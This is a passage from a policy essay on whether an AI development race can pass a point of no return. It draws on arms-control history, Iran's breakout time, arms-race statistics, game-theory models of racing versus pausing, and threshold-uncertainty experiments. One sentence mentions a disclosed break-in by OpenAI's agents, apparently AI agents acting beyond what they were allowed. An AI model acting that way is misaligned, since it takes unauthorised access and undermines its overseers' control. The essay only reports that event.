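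However, the loss of verification wasn't permanent. In the 1970s American negotiators proposed a cruder way of counting. Once a country had tested any missile of a given type with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never ratified, adopted this rule. Potter thought even a ban was still possible, and called the idea that the last chance had been lost a "myth". He proposed forbidding further test flights of the MIRVed land-based missiles that both sides already had. The US Air Force had told Congress that cutting its test launches from 43 a year to between 5 and 10 would seriously reduce its confidence in its missiles, so a ban on test flights might have led commanders to choose to replace them. Nobody tried it, and Potter had expected the armed forces and their suppliers to object.

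The inspections that Scoville thought unacceptable became routine after the Cold War. START I, signed in 1991, let each side look under the nose cones of some of the other's missiles. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002. The United States still reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, finishing in June 2014, while Russia kept multiple warheads on many of its land-based missiles. Inspections stopped in 2020 and had not resumed when the last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

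Scoville and Muskie correctly identified a technical threshold before deployment. For about twenty years, agreements avoided the problem only by assuming the worst about every missile of a tested type. Scoville and Muskie were less accurate about how long the two governments would refuse inspections. Even so, the United States took 44 years from the first deployment to remove the extra warheads from its land-based missiles.

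### A naval race that slowed down

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made every older one obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could now compete from a more equal start, and in 1908 it began ordering four large modern warships a year. British ministers warned in March 1909 that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912. After a public outcry, Britain ordered eight in one year. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Parliament that if arms spending kept growing at that rate, it would sooner or later submerge civilisation.

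Germany had nine such ships in the spring of 1912. From that year it ordered only two or three a year, and in February 1913 its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, said he could accept a British lead of 16 to 10. The two countries had not reached an agreement. A British mission to Berlin failed in 1912 because Germany wanted a promise of neutrality that Britain wouldn't give.

Two restoring forces seem to have acted on the race. Battleships were expensive and Britain kept outbuilding Germany, which made the competition look hopeless. Germany also needed the money for its army, as Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan. Historians disagree about how much each mattered. If Britain's shipbuilding mattered most, the race ended because the leading country was determined to outbuild its rival, which counts against the view that only an agreement can end a race. If the army's needs mattered most,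 escalation moved from sea to land rather than ending.

In Richardson's terms, fatigue was stronger than people in 1909 had supposed. The ministers wrongly assumed that Germany would build as many ships as its shipyards could. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a rival will use every chip it owns to go as fast as possible.

### Mobilisation in July 1914

The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway timetables imposed the First World War on Europe's statesmen. Each army planned to send its men to the border by train in a fixed order. Russia mobilised more slowly than Germany, and Germany had the tightest schedule because it planned to defeat France before Russia was ready. Every day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made this plan less likely to work. On Taylor's account, the point of no return was Russia's order for general mobilisation on 30 July.

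Soldiers had identified this threshold long before. In 1892 the French general Raoul de Boisdeffre told Tsar Alexander III that to mobilise was to declare war, and the tsar replied that he understood it the same way.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reexamines the argument in *New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017). On 24 and 25 July, Russia decided to begin preparations short of mobilisation. It tried to keep them secret because it knew they could provoke Germany, but German generals found out. On 28 July their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wrote that the military situation was getting worse for Germany by the day. The Russian general in charge of mobilisation later said that war had been certain since the decisions of 24 July.

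Trachtenberg thinks this goes too far. Early on 30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. The next day Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they refused a reasonable German proposal. By then Russia had ordered general mobilisation. Trachtenberg accepts that the order cut short negotiations that would normally have led to an agreement, but adds that governments had begun to negotiate seriously only because military preparations had made war a real danger. The preparations were therefore both reinforcing feedback and a restoring force, and he doesn't think anyone could have known beforehand which effect would be stronger.

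Frightening events in an AI race may push governments to negotiate but also give them reasons to hurry. If so, an observer could see the same events before an agreement and before a collapse, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to place a threshold in a crisis.

Others in the forum doubt that the mobilisations mattered so much. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to any settlement on offer, because they expected Russia to become too strong for them. If he is right, the exact order in which countries mobilised matters little. Robert Jervis, who introduces the forum, is confident that historians will never agree for long about the causes of the war. Ministers could hardly have dated the point of no return within a few days if historians can't do so after a century of archival research.

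The railways were less of a trap than Taylor described. Ham writes in *War by train timetable* that the trains were difficult but not technically impossible to stop. On 1 August the Kaiser, who briefly thought that Britain might keep France out of the war, ordered Moltke to send the army only against Russia. Moltke said this was impossible, but the general who had run the railway department later wrote a book to show that it could have been done.

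Mobilising troops had also not always led to war. In the winter of 1912–13, Austria-Hungary and Russia both strengthened their forces along their border for months, then stood them down. Some historians call 1914 an "improbable war" because the powers had managed such crises before. Levy, Mulligan and colleagues (2014) discuss this view in *Beginning the Great War*. Anyone watching for mobilisation as a sign of war would have had a false alarm about eighteen months before the war began.

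### Thirty years of warnings about Iran

Officials have named a point of no return for Iran's nuclear programme many times, usually with a date. In 2004 the Los Angeles Times' *Israel May Have Iran in Its Sights* reported that Israel might attack if it believed Iran was approaching such a point. In January 2005 Shaul Mofaz, the Israeli defence minister, said Iran would reach it within a year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Iran nears nuclear ‘point of no return’* (2005). He meant the point at which Iran could enrich uranium, which means concentrating the rare form of uranium that can power a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb.

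Two months later, a secret cable from US Embassy Tel Aviv (2005) recorded that senior Israelis defined the point differently and gave different dates for it. Mofaz defined it as operating the enrichment cycle, and Meir Dagan, the head of the intelligence service Mossad, defined it as no longer needing foreign help to do so. Later warnings appear in AIJAC's *Israel and the Iranian nuclear issue* (2012), in an article by Walz (2013), in *Netanyahu*, and in a report by The Week (2025).

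| Date | Claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Israeli assessments: Iran will have a bomb by 1998 at the latest | It had none |
| January 2005 | Mofaz: enrichment, the point of no return, is less than a year away | Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium |
| Early 2005 | Israel's atomic energy experts: Iran could enrich within six months of ending its suspension of the work | Iran resumed the work in January 2006 and succeeded by April |
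| January 2012 | Defence Minister Ehud Barak: Iran is drifting into an "immunity zone", where hardly any strike could stop it | Israel did not strike until 2025, when it and the United States wrecked the known plants |
| October 2013 | Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, as Walz reports: Iran has passed the point of no return | Iran accepted limits the next month and stricter ones in 2015 |
| June 2025 | Israel's military: Iran is "approaching the point of no return" | Israel attacked the same day |

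The atomic energy experts did best. They estimated how long Iran would need once it decided to go ahead, without forecasting the decision itself. Mofaz's date was also close, about three months too early. But enrichment was not a point of no return, because Iran later agreed to give up most of its enriched uranium and about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

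Barak's immunity zone depended on who would attack. Iran was moving centrifuges into a plant inside a mountain at Fordow, out of reach of Israel's bombs but not of the heaviest American ones, so it would become too late for Israel to attack before it became too late for the United States. RUSI notes that the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, reportedly thought in February 2012 that Israel would probably strike between April and June, before Iran entered the zone, but Israel waited thirteen years.

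Nobody can now check the claim of June 2025, because the attack changed what happened next. Reports published on the same day also worded the claim differently. The Week quoted the military as saying Iran was approaching the point, while *‘We Had No Choice’* (Benson, 2025) reported that Iran had already reached it. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

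These warnings also helped Israel press Europe and the United States to put more pressure on Iran, because a deadline made the matter more urgent. The warnings may have been sincere, but this motive is a reason to give more weight to technical staff's private estimates than to ministers' public statements.

### Breakout time

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers relied on a threshold people could calculate, called *breakout time*, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it started now. It depends on how many centrifuges the country has, how good they are, and how enriched its existing uranium is.

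The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, as enough for one weapon. Producing that much at 90% purity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work. The agreement let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges of an old design, each of which does about 0.9 units a year, so the work would take about 14 months. Iran could also keep a small stock of slightly enriched uranium, which would cut the time to just under a year.

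The negotiators wanted a year because inspectors would probably notice a breakout within weeks, leaving governments most of a year to respond.

After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded its limits and enriched some of its uranium to 60%. Enriching that uranium further to make enough for a bomb takes only about 60 units of enrichment work, which the centrifuges allowed in 2015 could do in five days. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about twelve days. The measure worked in that everyone could see the time shrinking, but the European parties did not restore United Nations sanctions until September 2025.

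Breakout time also leaves out the months needed to build the weapon and, above all, the decision to build one, so a short breakout time doesn't mean that a bomb is coming. In 2011 James Clapper, then the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that he did not know whether Iran would eventually decide to build a bomb, according to a timeline in the Christian Science Monitor. Iran later spent years within weeks of breakout, apparently without deciding to build one.

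Since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has been able to calculate its breakout time. The IAEA's last estimate, which Murphy reports, was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to about 60% on the day the attack began. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten weapons. The IAEA can no longer establish how much is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The day before the attack, it had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have still not seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

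A second war began in February 2026. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Israeli officials had predicted this. According to the 2005 embassy cable, they told the Americans that an attack would only delay the programme, and that Iran would use it as an excuse to stop cooperating with the IAEA. The strikes did enormous damage to the known plants, but they also deprived the attackers of their best measurement of how close Iran was to a bomb. That is a strong reason to be wary of sabotage as a way to control an AI race.

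### Do arms races lead to war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 disputes between major powers, a larger set than the four famous cases. He measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so his index was high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes with an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the 71 without one.

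Other researchers soon objected. Miller (2025), who reviews the rival results and adds his own, explains that nobody could reproduce Wallace's index and that it might have counted cases in which only one side was arming. Wallace had also counted each world war as many separate cases, one for each pair of countries, so a few very large events supplied most of his evidence. When Paul Diehl recoded the data in 1983, most of the effect disappeared. In 1997, Susan Sample tried several combinations of measures and lists of disputes.

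The last column below treats an arms race as an alarm and gives its noise-to-signal ratio, as for the currency crises (lower is better).

| | Became wars, with an arms race | Became wars, without one | Share of wars that followed an arms race | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 88% | 0.08 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 25% | 0.54 |
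| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 45% | 0.38 |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 10% | 0.35 |

The difference in Diehl's data could easily be due to chance, but the one in Sample's almost certainly isn't. A gap that large would turn up about three times in 10,000 if arms races and war were unrelated. Miller finds a similar gap in a much longer list of confrontations between rivals, although he warns that his measure of a military build-up is unfinished. The link between arms races and war is real but much weaker than Wallace thought. Disputes with an arms race became wars about two or three times as often as those without one, not twenty times as often. Most disputes with an arms race did not become wars, and in Miller's data nine wars in ten had no arms race before them.

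*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) also found that many pairs of countries whose arms races seemed to end peacefully were at war within five years, so some apparent false alarms were only early. But a longer horizon makes any alarm look better, because rivals have more time to go to war for unrelated reasons. The Anglo-German naval race would be hard to classify for the same reason. It had faded by 1913, and the two countries were at war in 1914.

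None of this shows that arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, ask whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries that expect to fight will probably arm beforehand, and in that case limiting their weapons wouldn't remove the reason for the war. For AI, the figures are at most a rough guide to whether a race between states makes war more likely, and they don't show whether anyone could still stop the race.

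### Which thresholds people could see coming

The successful forecasts in these cases were nearly all technical, and nearly all conditional. One was that if both sides deployed MIRVs, satellites wouldn't be able to verify a ban. Another was that if Iran ended its suspension, it could enrich uranium within six months. These forecasts depended on what satellites can detect or how fast centrifuges work, not on what governments wanted. The closest equivalent in an AI race is losing the ability to verify an agreement as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

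Forecasts that depended on a decision did much worse. British ministers misjudged how many battleships Germany would order, Israeli analysts expected an Iranian bomb by 1998, and Panetta reportedly expected an Israeli strike in 2012. By July 1914, soldiers had known about the mechanism for decades, but nobody could predict from it which Balkan crisis would set it off. Some theories of why wars are so hard to predict also apply to any threshold that rivals can move by their own choices. At least one forecast of this kind was right, because Israelis in 2005 correctly predicted how Iran would react to an attack.

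People were also too quick to call a technical threshold irreversible. Scoville and Barak had each identified only the point at which one measure would stop working. Counting rules, inspectors and heavier bombs later partly replaced those measures. It would be unwise to expect the same luck with AI. Inspectors took more than twenty years to get their first look under a nose cone, and software improvements that halve the number of chips needed every eight months leave much less time.

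Four cases can't establish any of this firmly. If every technical forecast had an even chance of being right, two successes in a row would happen a quarter of the time. The cases are also famous, and people remember Scoville partly because he turned out to be right. Critics of other weapons may have announced last chances that nobody remembers because nothing came of them. The record can also understate the danger, because a race that never crossed its threshold may have come very close. No proxy conflict of the Cold War turned into a war between the great powers, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that this was because a continuously high risk was managed successfully, and sometimes only barely.

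A fairer test would start with claims about arms races instead of the races themselves. Researchers could search parliamentary records and newspapers for every official statement since 1900 that an arms race was about to become unstoppable. They could sort the statements into technical and political ones before looking up what happened, then count how many of each were right.

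## Thresholds that depend on rivals' decisions

Forecasts about past arms races mostly failed when they depended on what a government would decide, and the threshold in an AI race depends partly on such decisions. It can therefore shift with what people expect, unlike the water level at which a flood barrier fails. A company's willingness to slow down depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and theirs depends on what they expect of it.

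### Where the best choice flips

Game theorists can calculate such a threshold exactly once they choose their assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

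Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth e × s to it. But it also runs a slightly greater risk of disaster in the one case in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, the formula gives 1 or more, so every team takes full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. With two teams and μ = 1, the threshold is an enmity of 0.5. The risk is 33% at an enmity of 0.75 and 50% at 1. With five teams and the same μ, the threshold falls to 0.2. Because the risk rises smoothly from zero, nobody would see a jump as the race crossed the threshold.

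What the teams know matters as much as how they feel about one another. For two teams with μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams don't know who is ahead, but telling them raises it to 42%. Once every team's capability is public, the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, so the threshold is a size of lead instead of a level of enmity.

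*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that players copy whoever is doing well. Players who skip safety develop AI faster, by a factor f, but risk a setback in which they lose everything. In a short race for a large prize, safe development is better for the group if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/f, but it spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3f). When skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. The risk could therefore double from 35% to 70% with little change in behaviour, even though everyone would have been better off developing safely throughout.

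Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause out of self-interest. Two states each choose whether to race or pause in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control costs both states C, which can be much greater than 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, there is none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but less so when σ, the uncertainty about the technology, is high. For two equally capable states, pausing is the better choice under these conditions:

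if the rival pauses: C ≥ W × (1 − exp(−B)) / 0.3 − 1

if the rival races: C ≥ 0.85 × W × (exp(B) − 1) / 0.3 − 1

Here B is 0.15/σ, the advantage that racing gives. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Below the first, both states race. Above the second, both pause. In between, each state wants to do what the other does, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to pause:

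| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | Pause if the chance that the rival pauses is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | never pause |
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 10 | always pause |

At a cost of 4, each government would pause only if it thought the other had more than a 31% chance of pausing. If both put that chance at 40%, both would pause. If a spying scandal lowered both estimates to 25%, both would race, although the technology had not changed. Each would then see the other racing and have no reason to stop. This is a form of hysteresis, because restoring the friendlier mood from before the scandal might not be enough to stop them once each has watched the other race. The point of no return would be the last moment when anyone could still convince each government that the other's chance of pausing was above 31%.

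These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. Doubling σ lowers the upper one from 8.86 to 2.16. A large lead also gives the two states different thresholds. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the follower does once C is above 1.35, but the follower races whatever the leader does until C reaches 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower races.

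The model probably makes pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and without the risk, whereas a real moratorium would postpone the prize for everyone. The two states also choose only once. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow as people worry more about AI, and they cite a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They may be right that it will grow, but no poll can show whether a government thinks losing control would be 1.5 or 2 times as bad as winning would be good, and in this model that difference decides whether it would ever pause.

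### Why rivals hide where they would stop

An observer could ask a government which row of the table it is in, but James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why the answer might be of little use. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and can instead fight for all of it, at a cost of $20 each. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split can give both that much.

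The two states could discover their mistake by comparing what they know. But each also wants a good deal, and can gain by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, or by concealing them when revealing them would help its opponent prepare. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once, partly because it had much better intelligence. Japan was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms by correcting the Russians. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation of the Japanese plan would have helped them defeat it.

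A stated intention becomes believable when it requires a sacrifice that a less determined speaker wouldn't make. Any AI company can say that it would stop if everyone else did, since this sounds responsible and commits it to nothing. Anthropic's delay of its next model is better evidence of willingness to slow down, because it gave up a good part of its lead. A statement in a share prospectus is also somewhat credible, since investors can sue a company that misleads them. Fearon warns that the most convincing signals of resolve can be dangerous, because a state may have to risk war to show that it isn't bluffing. Similarly, a government that wanted to show it would never accept second place in AI might have to cut safety testing where its rival could see.

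Fearon's premise fits willingness better than capability. Companies sell their models, so rivals can test them and learn the minimum a competitor can do. Only a few people know what a company would do if its rival paused, and even they may not know until it happens.

Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that if some visible sign reliably showed that a crisis was about to become a war, the governments involved would see it too and adjust their demands to avoid fighting. The remaining wars must therefore come from things the governments could not see beforehand. Gartzke thinks researchers may learn to anticipate crises, but will do little better than chance at picking out the ones that become wars. By the same reasoning, rivals in an AI race would already have taken into account any threshold they could see, and only the unseen ones would surprise them.

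But an event can be unpredictable in a single case and still have a known probability. Gartzke uses the same $100. State A knows that fighting would cost it $20 but doesn't know what it would cost state B, and it has to make a demand that B will either accept or fight over. He concludes that war and peace are equally likely, but this isn't true in general. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. A does best to demand $65, and B fights if its cost is below $15, which happens 30% of the time. If A learned that B's cost was at least $20, it would do best to demand $70, which B would always accept. In this example, A can avoid war by learning a narrower range for B's cost, without learning the exact amount.

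Gartzke's argument also requires that states' beliefs be right on average. If leaders tend to overestimate how fast their rivals are moving, as British ministers did with German battleships, an outsider who knew about this tendency could predict more than the leaders could. Gartzke also accepts that someone who could see what both sides were hiding might predict a war. An evaluator working inside several competing AI companies would be in roughly that position, and could see, for instance, that two companies were each cutting their tests because each wrongly believed the other had already done so.

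People can also hide their preferences from their own colleagues. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), uses this to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, so a government that appears unshakeable can lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. In *Now out of Never*, about the fall of the Eastern European governments in 1989, Kuran adds that people who hid their views had misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed.

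A small difference in one company's threshold can decide whether a slowdown spreads. Imagine ten AI companies. The first would slow down alone, the second if one other had done so, the third if two had, and so on, so all ten end up slowing down. If the second company instead waits for two others, only the first slows down. An observer who knew the companies' average willingness almost perfectly could therefore still predict the wrong outcome. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces this kind of model to the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling.

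Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading company to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause. By the end of July, employees of rival companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word it. Perhaps many of them had wanted this for years and were waiting for others to speak up. But OpenAI had disclosed the break-in by its agents only a week earlier, and that news may have changed their minds. Regular anonymous surveys of employees could show whether private support had been high all along, as Kuran's explanation implies, or jumped after the news.

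Hidden preferences also make it harder to tell whether a race has become irreversible. An AI race might look unstoppable because the people who would like to stop it don't know how many others agree, which is also why the East German regime looked secure. If so, the belief that nobody else would slow down is weak evidence that nobody would, though it may still keep everyone racing.

People can know the conditions for a flip without knowing its date, which answers all three arguments. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) applies this approach to Kuran's theory, using computer simulations to find what makes sudden political shifts more or less likely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it is enough to know roughly which of three ranges a government is in. In the lowest range, it would race even if its rival paused, so only a change in its incentives would help, such as penalties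 or a smaller prize for winning. In the middle range, it needs assurance that the other side will pause, so money is better spent on verification. In the top range, it will pause anyway. A diplomat could act sensibly knowing only that the cost is "somewhere between 2 and 8", and Gartzke's objection doesn't apply because nobody is trying to predict a date.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

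Economists have tested whether people can cooperate to stay on the safe side of a threshold when they don't know where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student got €11 to spend and €20 that could only cover losses. They could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and made pledges, but neither was binding.

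When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. When only the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions fell to an average of 77 chips, and every group suffered the loss. The share of players who gave at least as much as they had pledged also fell, from 98% with the known threshold to 18% with the uncertain one.

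The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold reduces the value of giving one more chip. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others are giving 135 in total, a player who gives 14 chips instead of 15 saves €0.95 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip near the top of the range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player, but the chip still costs €0.95. In general, cooperation can sustain itself only if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, here 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

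Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ten groups at each of five ranges. (The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the earlier ones so closely that they probably come from the same groups.)

| Where the threshold could be | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
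|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | none |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | none |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | none |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, no group avoided it, although the range was only ten chips wider. Narrowing the range from 20 chips to 10 therefore greatly improved the groups' chances, while narrowing it from 100 to 20 had no noticeable effect.

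A real warning would arrive partway through, after people had got used to not cooperating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried this with 240 people in Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player started with $40 and could pay in up to $4 a round. If the total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and in the sixth round some of those got a surprise warning that narrowed the range:

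| What the group knew | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| The threshold is $120 | 90% |
| It is between $0 and $240, with no warning | 30% |
| A warning narrows it to between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| A warning narrows it to between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Even after that warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe.

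The experiments suggest that better forecasts of an AI race could help very little until they become very precise. The warning that worked gave a range of only 10% on either side of its central estimate. If the central estimate for an AI race were 24 months, forecasters would have to be sure that the threshold lay between about 22 and 26 months away. The range in the earlier example was 9 to 48 months, and experts would probably disagree by more than that.

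Reducing what groups give up by cooperating can have the same effect as a better forecast. If the net cost of an expensive chip fell by half, the dividing line would double to 31.6, and groups facing a range of 30 chips would have a reason to cooperate. For AI companies, a safety test that took half as long might have this effect. Barrett and Dannenberg also recommend changing the incentives in other ways, and give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. A comparable rule for AI would be to sell advanced AI chips only to countries that accept inspections, which could work only while the countries that refused couldn't make equally good chips themselves.

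The laboratory game differs from an AI race in ways that mostly make cooperation harder in the race. A player who held back chips saved a few euros but gained no power over the others, whereas a company that refuses to slow down also pulls ahead of those that do. The players could see exactly what everyone had contributed, but rivals in AI might dispute each other's contributions for months. Most importantly, a computer chose the threshold at random and the players couldn't move it. In an AI race, a failed attempt to cooperate could lower the threshold by destroying trust.

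In other respects the race may be easier, because the few companies and two governments that matter most meet repeatedly, can sign binding agreements and have far more than €15 at stake. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when the damage grew with each missing contribution. Telling people that a threshold exists may therefore help even if nobody can say where it is.

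### When an announcement helps and when it does harm

Publishing a threshold can help rivals by giving them the same place to stop, which Schelling called a *focal point*. He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Each person could expect the other to think of it, even though it was no better than other places. In the chip experiment with a known threshold, the most common contribution was 15, an equal share of 150.

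A focal point doesn't have to match the true threshold, but it has to come earlier. A simple rule is often better than an accurate one. "No AI system may train its successor without a person's approval" is easier to agree on than a rule that AI may lead up to 40% of research, because once people accept 40%, there is no clear reason to forbid 45%. Rivals would still have to define approval, but they would at least be arguing about the same rule.

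But agreeing on a line doesn't give anyone a reason to respect it. The students who faced a threshold between 100 and 200 chips had an obvious safe target of 200, or 20 each, but only 29% proposed it and two players out of a hundred gave 20. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a focal point can help in the middle range, where each state would pause if it expected the other to do so. Below that range, a focal point wouldn't help, because each state would cheat even if it expected the other to pause.

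An announcement can also make people hurry. If a government says that whoever first automates AI research will dominate the world, it warns of a danger but also advertises a prize. Suppose two equally matched states rate the harm from losing control at 1.2, and each believes the loser would still get 30% of the benefit. Each would then be willing to pause if it expected the other to. If the announcement convinced them that the winner would take everything, the lower threshold would rise from 0.81 to 1.59, and both would race. The warning would have to raise their estimate of the harm by about a third to make them willing to pause again on the same condition.

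The worst reaction would be an attack. Fearon compares this to two gunmen who would both rather live in peace, but who each know that the other could shoot them in the back. In the $100 example, two evenly matched states can agree on a split as long as attacking first gives no great advantage. If whoever attacks first has a 75% chance of winning, attacking is worth $75 − $20 = $55 to each state, so they would need $110 between them to keep the peace, and there is only $100. A peaceful split is possible only if that chance is no higher than 70%, so a fairly modest change in technology can turn a stable peace into one that neither side can trust.

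Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which works only if everyone knows which steps could follow, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Knowing this also makes a state less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the threat of sabotage more realistic than a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause. States could also use the threat to demand inspections.

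*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence, because states hide what they can do and can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this danger when they write that the mere pursuit of a decisive weapon could tempt rivals to act while they still can.

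The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest at the threshold. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, using an estimate of progress that the rival has reason to misrepresent. In the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a project becomes a target when any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, so the threshold depends on the most nervous government. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easy to hide. Hiding it may avoid a crisis, but sabotage won't deter a developer that blames its own software for the failure.

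However, the window for sabotage may close slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. A state that can disable its rival's project as easily next year as today has no need to rush. Deterrence by sabotage should therefore be most stable while AI development needs large, visible sites. It would become much less stable once a few hundred chips in an unknown building were enough, which is also when inspections would stop working. Relying on sabotage as a substitute for verification would be unwise, because both are likely to fail at about the same time.

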